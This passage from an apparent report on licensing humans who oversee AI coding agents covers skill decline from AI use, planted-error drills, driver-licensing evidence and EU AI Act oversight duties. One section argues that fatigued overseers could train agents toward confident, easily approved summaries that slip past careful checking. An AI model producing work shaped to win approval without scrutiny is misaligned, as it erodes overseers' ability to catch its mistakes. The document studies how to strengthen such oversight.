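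The largest gap was on debugging questions, where people had to find and explain errors in code, the tested skill closest to oversight. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Within the assisted group, scores also differed widely between the patterns of use seen in screen recordings. People who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39%, those who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%, and those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

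The trial lasted about an hour and participants took the quiz straight afterwards, so it measured learning rather than forgetting. They also used a chat assistant and had to decide what to do with its answers. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because they demand less thought from the user.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code.

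| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The last row matters most for oversight, because judging a migration means predicting what it will do. The agent users did as well as the other students on the questions in that row. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how a page behaves even if they don't learn its code. The two groups also did about equally well when they had to add features without the agent, apparently because the agent users started with better code but understood it less.

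Among the agent users, the six who at some point accepted changes simply by sending another prompt scored 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for the seven who at some point accepted changes file by file. These samples are small, and the file-by-file reviewers knew more about web programming to begin with. Students in both groups had a fair idea of how well they understood their code, unlike the overconfident participants in some earlier studies, and the agent users still preferred the agent.

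Other studies had similar findings. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 18 pairs of students built applications with agents, and most of the students surveyed could not explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People also asked more when help was easier to get, and an agent on auto-approve makes it about as easy to get as possible.

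### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of agents weakens the abilities oversight requires. The user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan and judge the safety of each step, while the agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is right because it passed its tests. They then get less practice at careful judgment and become less able to step in when it matters.

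Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers' fatigue could make the agents harder to oversee. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and simplified plans, which the next overseer will find even easier to approve without careful checking.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence it cites concerns people who use AI to write, code or diagnose rather than supervise an agent. The Norwegian results also give reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. The argument about training is plausible, but it depends on how much weight developers give to approvals, and they could check those approvals against other evidence.

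Mitchell and colleagues want developers to change how agents present their work, and employers to change how people oversee agents. Some of their remedies would look like this at the shop.

| Remedy | At the shop | Decline it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The specialist records a verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation | Both |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a piece of work and shows all its changes together | Attention |
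| Automated checks | Software confirms that a backup exists, so nobody has to remember to look | Attention |
| Breaks and shifts | Two people divide a long watch | Attention |
| Rotation | The specialist alternates between work with the agent and work without it | Both |
| Unaided practice | Everyone who approves migrations regularly writes some by hand | Skill |
| Planted errors | A missed one leads to a break, a change of task or retraining | Both |

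They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data in appraisals. They want employers to drop output targets that punish careful checking. The automated check may be the best safeguard in the table, because it works just as well when the overseer has stopped paying attention.

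Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second point is stronger, since an overseer who learns how one model behaves may have to start again with the next.

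### Can supervising build a skill of its own?

An overseer who no longer writes migrations might become better at spotting the mistakes agents make. The shop needs someone who can recognise a bad migration, and forgetting some of the commands used to write one may not matter much.

There is some evidence that working with AI can build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with the colonoscopy software later did better on measures of quality than those who trained without it. The study was small, covering only six doctors, and relied on existing records. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and measured how strongly their practice records showed a pattern linked to AI use. A stronger pattern was associated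 with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to practise more effectively, while others used it to avoid practising.

Supervising an agent is unlikely to teach people much by itself. In Dissanayake and colleagues' trial, frequent delegation brought no advantage. Bainbridge's account suggests this is because people need feedback to learn, and overseers seldom get it. An organization that wants its overseers to improve on the job will have to tell them which of the agent's bad actions they missed.

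### What works against the decline

Experiments have ruled out several obvious ways to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but false alarms also rose.

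Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes, and only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or in a burst, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common.

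Planted errors could therefore keep overseers alert as well as test them. But Becker and colleagues' extra displays made up a sixth of the total, far more than the share of fake threats in airport screening. Also, when people had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter the extra displays showed more often. So if the shop plants only migrations with missing backups, its overseers may get better at noticing missing backups but not much better at noticing other errors.

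A second reader may help as much as inserting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers into the images did not help readers detect more cancers than having two people read them. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether a second reader overcomes the prevalence effect, so the shop shouldn't rely on a second signature alone.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop can avoid this by telling overseers right after each planted error that the agent didn't make it. Telling them need not stop the planted errors from working. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, feedback appeared only on the extra displays, so the students could tell afterwards which displays were extra, and they still found more targets.

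There is less evidence for regular unaided practice, although it is the most natural way to keep a skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. American airline pilots must similarly have made recent takeoffs and landings. Operators may not need much persuading, since at one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop them switching to manual. But neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues report a trial showing how much practice an overseer needs, or whether writing migrations keeps people good at judging the ones an agent writes.

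Simulated practice also can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For example, an overseer could practise working out what an unfamiliar migration would destroy and how to recover it, instead of only memorising the faults in past tests.

### How long a licence should last

An expiry date on a licence to monitor an agent can protect against fading skill, but it does little about wandering attention, which can set in within the first hour of a watch. The licence should therefore also limit how long someone may watch without a break. If Mackworth's half-hour limit applies to activity logs, the shop should not rely much on someone who watches a log all afternoon, whatever their test score.

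Nobody can yet calculate the right expiry date. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest records of AI use don't measure learning, and the experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants. The studies above followed people for between about an hour and several years, and none tracked the skill of people overseeing agents.

The Polish study, in which the detection rate fell by about a fifth, is still useful as a pessimistic guide. If the specialist's hit rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 80% to 63%. With the earlier invented figures, that is almost exactly the level at which requiring approval stops being better than a ban. A first retest after three months would therefore be a sensible precaution. If the specialist's score held up, as the Norwegian results suggest it might, the shop could extend the licence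 to six months and then to a year.

A retest also has to be large enough to show a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 63%, the shop would need about 110 planted errors in each of the two tests it compares. If these were scattered through ordinary work at the rate assumed earlier, they would take more than four months to appear, and a three-month licence would expire before then.

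Drills are faster than scattered errors, since a set of 220 migrations, half of them faulty, would take less than four hours at a minute each. People are more alert when they expect errors, so their scores on both drills would be too high, but a fall from one drill to the next would still suggest that their skill had faded. Scattered errors are still the better check on attention. A company with ten overseers could collect 110 of these errors in about two weeks by pooling their results, which would show whether the group was getting worse but not which overseers were.

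Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The same will be true of overseers' licences, because as the shop's agent improves, overseers will see fewer real mistakes and more of their practice will have to come from drills. For actions whose damage the shop can absorb, the drills will eventually cost more than the mistakes they help people catch. The shop would then do better to let the licence for those actions lapse and stop asking anyone to check them.

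## Have graduated licences and skill tests reduced harm?

A licence for overseers justifies its tests and drills only if it prevents harm. No published study seems to have tested such a licence on people who oversee AI agents. The best available evidence comes from teenage driving, where many governments have for decades lifted restrictions in stages. There are also two cases from technology companies, Tesla's driving score and a disputed report that Amazon told junior engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

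Graduated driver licensing usually has three stages, according to the Cochrane review *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011). Learners may drive only with a fully licensed adult in the car. At the intermediate stage, new drivers may drive alone, but not in some of the conditions that are most dangerous for them, such as late at night or with several friends in the car. A full licence removes these restrictions. The stages suggested earlier for the shop's overseers follow the same pattern, with a copy of the database as the lower-risk setting.

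However, drivers move to the next licence stage mainly by reaching a certain age, holding a permit for a set time and keeping a clean record. They usually have to pass a road test too, but most applicants eventually pass. The evidence on driver licensing is therefore mostly about restricting beginners, and less about matching privileges to proven skill.

### Fewer crashes among 16-year-olds

Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, mostly from the United States and Canada. Nearly all found that crashes fell after a government introduced graduated licensing, but none was a randomised trial. Changes in roads, cars and the economy can also affect crash rates, so the reviewers subtracted the change in older drivers' crash rates where they could. In one programme, crashes per head fell by 34% among 16-year-olds and by 13% among drivers aged 25 and over, a difference of 21 percentage points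 that licensing might explain.

With this adjustment, the median fall among 16-year-olds was 11% in the first year after the change and 15.5% in later years. (The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the first-year figure, which conflicts with its results section.) The reviewers did not pool the studies because the programmes and methods differed too much. A later review, *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, pooled five studies and found 19% fewer road accidents, but rated the evidence low quality.

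Comparing young drivers with older ones can substantially change the estimated effect of a licensing law. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* (Gicquel, Ordonneau and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Kaafarani and colleagues of a change in the law in Massachusetts. Crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17 after the change, but they also fell by 15% among drivers aged 25 to 29, who were too old for the law to affect. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as the Cochrane reviewers did in their method, leaves 22 percentage points that the law might explain. Similarly, a company that introduced licences for overseers in the same month as a better agent could wrongly credit the licences with an improvement that the agent brought to all overseers.

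The Australian state of Queensland tightened its graduated licensing scheme in July 2007. Learners under 25 had to hold a permit for a year instead of six months and log 100 hours of supervised driving. In their first year of driving alone, they could carry only one passenger under 21, not counting family, between 11 pm and 5 am. In *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018) tracked crashes for several years before and after the change.

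| Yearly change in Queensland after July 2007 | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with a death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (learners and provisional drivers), per licence | down 13.1% | down 5.4% |
| Provisional drivers only, per licence | down 9.3% | down 3.6% |
| Fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29, per licence | down 6.7% | down 2.4% |
| Novices' crashes as a share of everyone's | down 3.0% | no detectable change |

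The figure in the top row is much smaller when novices are compared with other drivers. Novices' share of injury crashes was already falling by about 1% a year before the reform, so the reform can account for at most about two of the three points. Queensland's stated aim was to reduce deaths and serious injuries. On that measure, novices did no better than the state's other drivers, although provisional drivers did slightly better than drivers aged 25 to 29.

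The new rules also took effect at about the same time as a global economic downturn, which may have left young people with fewer jobs to drive to. Alcohol-related crashes among novices fell especially fast, by 18.6% a year, even though novices under 25 were already banned from drinking before they drove. Senserrick and colleagues suspect that the limit on night-time passengers helped, but the fall could also be explained by young people having less money to go out.

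### More deaths among 18-year-olds

*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) contains the most awkward finding for graduated licensing. The study analysed fatal crashes in every US state from 1986 to 2007. It compared places and periods that restricted both night driving and passengers (strong schemes) with those that restricted neither. In the table, a ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer drivers in fatal crashes per head of population.

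| Age | Ratio under strong schemes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.01 |
| 18 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.13 |
| 16 to 19 combined | 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.03 |

Fatal crashes are more common at 18 than at 16, so a 12% rise at 18 cancels much of a 26% fall at 16. Over all four years, the strong schemes may have prevented a few deaths or none, although the results for restricted drivers alone would have made the policy look like a clear success.

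One explanation for the rise is that some teenagers avoid the restrictions by waiting until they are 18, when most states no longer apply them, and then start driving alone with little practice, but few seem to wait for that reason. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) did find a high rate of injury crashes in the first year among people licensed at 18. However, *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2014) surveyed 1,039 people and found that 54% had a licence before they turned 18. Only 21% of the others said that avoiding the restrictions was a somewhat or very important reason for the delay. More of them had no car, could get around without driving or found petrol too expensive. Only about a third of those without a licence before 18 had one by 19, whereas many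 more would probably have got one at 18 if they had been waiting for the restrictions to end.

Another possibility is that the restrictions deprive teenagers of practice. Someone who has seldom driven at night or with friends must learn to do both at 18, without a supervisor. Or something else may have raised the risk for 18-year-olds in the states that passed strong laws. Masten and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

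Each explanation suggests a different precaution for the shop. If the problem is that some beginners are exempt, the shop should test everyone new to overseeing migrations, including a senior engineer hired last week. If the problem is lost practice, learners need to practise judging dangerous migrations on a copy of the database. Otherwise they won't have to judge a dangerous change, such as deleting a column, until the restrictions have ended.

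### Driving less or driving better

Graduated licensing could prevent crashes by making teenagers better drivers or by making them drive less. The difference matters for AI agents because only better driving would show that such a scheme builds skill.

Teenagers drive less under these laws. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2016), in *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*, used travel diaries from three national surveys in the United States. After they adjusted for trends among people in their early twenties, the laws were associated with about 20% less distance driven at ages 16 and 17. If the risk per kilometre stayed the same, driving less would by itself reduce crashes by about a fifth, which is more than the Cochrane reviewers' typical figure. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for 16-year-olds that runs from 2%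 to 37% less driving.

The Cochrane review also suggests that some of the benefit of graduated licensing came from having fewer teenagers with licences. When studies reported crashes both per head of population and per licensed driver, the fall per licensed driver was always smaller.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2008), in *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure*, found a clever way to separate the two effects without knowing how far anyone drove. They looked at crashes between two cars. Let *N* be the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and let *θ* be how many times as likely a teenager is to cause a crash. If teenagers and adults mix evenly on the roads, the three types of crash should occur in these proportions:

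two teenagers : a teenager and an adult : two adults = *θN*² : (1 + *θ*)*N* : 1

Suppose there is one teenager for every five adults (*N* = 0.2) and teenagers are three times as likely to cause a crash (*θ* = 3).

| For every 1,000 crashes between two adults (invented figures) | Two teenagers | A teenager and an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 120 | 800 |
| Half as many teenagers on the road | 30 | 400 |
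| As many teenagers, each half as risky | 60 | 500 |

If half as many teenagers drive, crashes between two teenagers fall to a quarter, because both drivers must be teenagers, while halving each teenager's risk only halves those crashes. The share of teenagers' crashes that involve two teenagers therefore shows whether fewer teenagers were driving or each was driving more safely, as long as teenagers don't cluster in the same places, such as the roads around a school.

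Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway applied this to police records from 12 states between 1990 and 2005. They concluded that the laws reduced crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds by limiting how much they drove, especially at night, and not by making them drive better. Their 2008 draft reported preliminary signs that teenagers became better drivers in the long run. The version published in 2010 does not include that result, and it reports no later improvement in driving among teenagers who had been through a graduated scheme.

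An overseers' licence could produce equally misleading results. In the earlier invented example, 1% of an agent's actions are bad and a novice stops 20% of those, so if the shop's novices review 1,000 migrations, eight bad ones get through. That number would fall to four if a new licence sent half of the migrations to other overseers, or if the novices kept all 1,000 but training helped them stop 60% of the bad ones. To tell whether novices have improved or are just doing less, the shop has to measure harm per migration reviewed, which stays at 0.8% in the first case and falls to 0.4% in the second.

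Having beginners approve fewer migrations still reduces harm if the other 500 go to someone better. The specialist stops 80% of bad migrations, so she would miss one of the five bad ones in that group, bringing the total missed to five instead of eight. The shop has an advantage over a parent here, because teenagers eventually have to drive themselves, while a new programmer might never need to approve a column deletion. But the shop could get this benefit without stages and tests, by keeping beginners' agents away from the most dangerous actions. If it later lifted that restriction without having trained anyone, the harm would return.

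The comparison with teenagers also fails in one respect, because a 16-year-old matures during a year as a learner. Russell and colleagues list immaturity, along with inexperience, as a main cause of teenage crashes. A new programmer of 30 would not mature comparably in a year, so a minimum period on an overseer's permit would have to reduce harm through practice alone.

Teenagers can also break the rules more easily than an agent's user can, because a law can't physically stop a car the way software can block a migration. Zhu and colleagues cite a California survey in which 44% of teenagers said they had adapted to the night-time restriction partly by driving at night anyway. The same survey found that many trips still took place with a parent in the car or earlier in the day, so teenagers often got where they wanted to go more safely. The new programmer could likewise take the safer option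 of asking the specialist, but could also copy the agent's script and run it by hand, which is no safer.

### Supervised practice and driving alone

If graduated schemes have not made teenagers noticeably better drivers, better training could help, but it is difficult because some skills take much longer to learn than others. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) explains that learners can steer, brake and keep in lane reasonably well after about six hours of instruction. Learning to judge what other drivers will do, notice hazards and pay attention throughout a dull journey takes far longer, and nobody knows how much practice learners need.

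A supervising adult also makes a learner seem more skilled than they are by choosing the road, pointing out dangers and discouraging showing off. Crash rates are low while learners drive with a supervisor, jump when they begin to drive alone, and then fall fastest over roughly the first six months or 1,000 miles. Simons-Morton and Ehsani conclude that skill shown under supervision does not transfer automatically to independent driving.

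The shop should expect something similar when an overseer goes from being one of two approvers to being the only one. A programmer who knows that the specialist will look at every migration may pick up hints from the specialist's questions, or read less carefully because somebody else is reading too. Recording a verdict before seeing the specialist's removes the hints, but the programmer still knows that the specialist will check the migration. The riskiest period may therefore be the first few weeks of sole approval. During those weeks, the shop could plant more errors than usual and have the specialist check a sample of decisions afterwards.

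Drivers also make many mistakes without crashing, so experience doesn't always correct them. Simons-Morton and Ehsani, like Bainbridge, stress the need for feedback, and they add that repetition alone may produce complacency. Logged hours are therefore a weak qualification for overseeing an agent, since someone who spent a hundred hours approving its sound migrations would mostly learn to approve migrations.

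Training can even increase harm. Russell and colleagues cite an earlier review that found several studies in which driver education was associated with more crashes, perhaps because it put more young drivers on the road. A short course that let new programmers approve migrations a month sooner could have the same effect, unless it improved their judgment enough to offset the extra migrations they approved.

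### Do driving tests predict crashes?

*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study relevant to testing. It linked the licence records of 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018 to police reports of later crashes. In the test, applicants steer a car around markers and then drive on the road while an examiner notes errors in skills such as turning, stopping and signalling.

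Each failed driving test before getting a licence was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more in the first year (95% confidence interval 5% to 12%). These figures are adjusted for age, neighbourhood income and education, and time spent with a learner's permit. Someone who passed on the third attempt would therefore have about 17% more crashes in the first year than a similar person who passed on the first (1.08²). Among people who had passed, the number of errors in the final test was barely related to crashes.

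This is some of the best evidence that a skill test can predict real harm, because it uses actual crashes in Ohio, whereas Buser and colleagues could compare baggage screeners' scores only with staged tests. But the association is modest. Drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had 176 crashes per 1,000 in their first year, against 98 in the richest tenth, a much larger gap than one or two failed tests would predict. The study also includes only people who eventually passed, so it can't show how many crashes the test prevented by keeping others off the road.

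An overseer's test record should include every attempt, not just the final pass. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20 planted errors. Someone who catches only 60% of bad migrations has about a 5% chance of passing by luck on one attempt, but about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. The shop could limit retakes, require training between them, or count all of a person's attempts together.

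Ohio also allows a rough comparison between people who had to train and people who didn't. Applicants under 18 need 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a professional instructor, 50 hours of practice and six months with a permit. Applicants 18 or older can take the test without any of this.

| Age when licensed | Failed the first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|---|
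| 16 | 21.6% | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 179.9 |
| 19 to 20 | 44.2% | 156.2 |
| 21 to 24 | 43.5% | 130.5 |

Sixteen-year-olds did better on the test than 18-year-olds, and their first-year crash rate was 19% lower after adjustment. This suggests that compulsory training may help, but Walshe and colleagues had no data on how far people drove, and the younger drivers were still under restrictions. Families who can pay for lessons at 16 may also differ in other ways. The oldest group had skipped the training and often failed the test, yet crashed about as rarely as the 16-year-olds, so neither training nor test results fully explain crash rates.

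Road safety research also offers some support for the rival position that the same limits should apply to everyone. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* (Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues, 2022) summarised 35 reviews of varying quality and found no evidence that educating people who already had a licence prevents crashes. Replacing junctions with roundabouts was associated with 30% to 50% fewer crashes, and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, was associated with 49% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Both measures protect good and bad drivers alike, much as an automatic backup protects good and bad overseers.

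### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla has come closer than anyone else to making a machine's autonomy depend on its user's score. In September 2021 it began scoring the driving of owners who asked for access to Full Self-Driving Beta, test software that steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets while the driver watches and takes over when necessary.

The score had five inputs: how often the car warned of a collision ahead, how much of the driver's braking was hard, how much of the turning was aggressive, how much time the driver spent too close to the car in front, and whether Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, had shut itself off because the driver ignored its warnings. Tesla combined them into a predicted collision frequency and turned that into a score. With its original coefficients rounded, the formula was

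predicted frequency = 0.683 × 1.014^*w* × 1.127^*h* × 1.020^*t* × 1.001^*f* × 1.317^*a*

score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted frequency

*w* is the number of collision warnings per 1,000 miles, and *h*, *t* and *f* are the percentages for hard braking, aggressive turning and close following. *a* is 1 if Autopilot shut itself off and 0 otherwise. A driver with zero on every input scored 100. With the other inputs at zero, 2% hard braking lowered the score to about 96, and a forced Autopilot shutdown lowered it to about 95.

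In October 2021 Tesla gave the software first to owners who had scored 100 over at least 100 miles. It lowered the required score to 99 within weeks, and then in steps to 80 by September 2022. In November 2022 it dropped the condition and let any owner in North America who had paid for the software switch it on.

Four of the five inputs measured how people drove by hand. Supervising the software is a different job, because the driver has to notice when the car is about to turn into the wrong lane and take over in time. Only the Autopilot input related to supervision, and it detected drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings but not those who watched the road and failed to recognise a mistake. The equivalent at the shop would be letting a programmer's agent run migrations unattended because the programmer writes good ones by hand.

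That test would have some value, given the link Berger and colleagues found between doing a task well alone and doing it well with AI advice. But no owner had to show any skill at correcting the software before getting it. Some owners also said they drove through yellow lights because braking for them could lower their score, an example of people driving less safely to get a better score.

Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, told investors in October 2021 that customers using the score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those not using it. These customers had volunteered, and many were driving carefully to get the software, so the figure doesn't show that scoring made them safer or that high scorers supervised the software well. Tesla does not appear to have published a controlled study of either question.

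The company had an unusually good opportunity to test the score as a licence when it lowered the score threshold from 100 to 80. It could have compared how often drivers with different scores failed to correct the same version of the software on similar roads. If drivers who scored 80 had done as well as those who scored 100, the score would have been useless as a licence, even if it predicted crashes in manual driving well. A company that makes coding agents could run this comparison by loosening permissions in steps and recording which overseers miss planted errors at each step.

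### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon memo required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that any such requirement exists. Because the rule may never have applied, we can't use this case to judge whether such rules reduce harm.

Other employers may find the reported rule attractive because it needs no test and a company can introduce it in a day using its existing job grades. It would also correctly require the new programmer at the shop, but not the specialist, to get a signature.

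It would do so only because the specialist happens to be senior in the relevant field. Under the same rule, a mid-level database engineer would need a senior web engineer's approval to run a migration, while the web engineer could run one without approval. Seniority is an untested substitute for oversight skill. Exempting senior staff also resembles the American practice of exempting new drivers who have turned 18, since an engineer with twenty years' experience may have started using agents last month.

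If failures fell after a company adopted such a rule, it would have the same trouble explaining the drop as researchers who study teenage drivers. Senior engineers might be catching bad changes, or junior engineers might be making fewer AI-assisted changes because they dislike waiting for a signature. Junior engineers might also have stopped mentioning that an AI helped. To find out, the company could plant faulty changes among those awaiting approval, count how many the senior engineers stop, and give the same changes to a group of junior engineers. If both groups stopped about the same number, a senior engineer's review would be adding little more than a second junior engineer's would.

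## Who would decide an overseer's level, and at what cost?

Somebody has to write the test for overseers, set the pass mark and change the agent's settings when a person passes or fails. The agent's maker, the employer, a professional body or the state could do this. Each has access to different evidence and has its own reasons to be too lenient or too strict.

### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it can observe | What it can enforce | What it gains from leniency | What it gains from strictness |
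|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's maker | Prompts, answers and interruptions across many customers | Settings in its own product | More use of its agent | Fewer embarrassing accidents |
| Employer | The work, the backups and the damage at one company | Agent settings, database accounts and job duties | Faster work | Less damage |
| Professional body | Test results from many workplaces | Its own certificate | More paying candidates | Prestige, and less competition for its members |
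| State | Incident reports and whatever it compels companies to hand over | Laws, inspections and fines | Lower costs for business | Less blame after an accident |

The maker is well placed to write the test because it can collect a new model's mistakes from thousands of customers soon after release, whereas the shop might wait years to see twenty bad migrations. But the maker usually can't tell whether a user wanted a column deleted or whether a backup exists elsewhere. It also tends to earn more when customers let agents run longer, and a company that sells autonomy may not keep a strict standard for long. Tesla, for example, lowered its required driving score in steps and then dropped the requirement.

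Employers know more about the work and pay for most of the damage. They can also see much of what their staff do with an agent. Anthropic's *Claude Code on Console to Enterprise migration* lists acceptance rates among the figures available to companies, and Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts of sessions on their employees' computers. An acceptance rate is a poor measure of skill, but a specialist could read the transcripts to see how a colleague handled a risky migration. But the manager who sets the deadline would probably set the pass mark too, and the customers whose phone numbers are at risk have no say in either.

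Testing may also take a small employer more time than it saves. Suppose a specialist needs ten minutes to prepare each faulty migration in the drill described earlier, which has 220 migrations, half of them faulty. Preparing the drill would take about 18 hours, and the overseer would need nearly four more to complete it. With the earlier invented figures, a good specialist's approval saves 1.7 minutes per migration compared with a ban, or about seven hours a year at 250 migrations. Running the drill for one overseer would therefore lose the employer time in the first year. If 100 employers shared the material, each would spend about four hours to save seven, although the shared test would fit each employer's database less well.

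A professional body could run a shared test, but its certificate would matter only if employers or the law required it. No such body seems to exist for people who oversee agents. The nearest example is CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a draft European standard. Standards bodies are evidently willing to define competence for a new AI occupation, though an ethicist's job is very different from an overseer's job of catching bad commands.

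The state can compel everyone else to take part, but it sees little of anyone's daily work, and even an audit may not reveal much. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure, like approval rates for permission prompts, doesn't show how carefully the officers checked them.

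It would make sense to divide the job. Makers could supply test material from their agents' real mistakes, an independent body could run the test and set pass marks, and employers could decide what each person who passed may approve. The state would then need to require the test only where a bad action could seriously harm outsiders.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act leaves most of the decision to employers. Article 26(2) requires "deployers" of high-risk AI systems, meaning organisations that use them under their own authority, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (text from the European Commission's *Article 26* page). The new programmer might have the authority to refuse a migration but lack the competence to see why they should. A specialist whose manager overrules every refusal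 lacks the authority. The article doesn't specify a test, and its next paragraph leaves employers free to organise oversight with their own staff and resources.

A company can't avoid these duties by adding a permission prompt. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, in the Commission's view, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person checks what it does.

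Article 14 mainly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. For example, it requires that a system enable its overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Awareness is a modest aim, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but not the overseer's skill. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

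Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies well beyond high-risk systems. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that under the Digital Omnibus, a law that simplifies the Act, organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, so a company must make an effort without having to achieve a particular result. An employer could comply by giving the new programmer a suitable course, even if the programmer learned little.

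The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Article 26(2), as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. The law firm William Fry, commenting on the drafts in May, also found no material change to the substance of the high-risk duties, including human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announcement.

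The shop's coding agent is probably not high-risk, so of these three articles only Article 4 would apply to it. A deployer's duties would not apply to the new programmer's hobby project, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

### How an employer could show that someone is competent

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but it is much harder to establish whether a person would press it in time.

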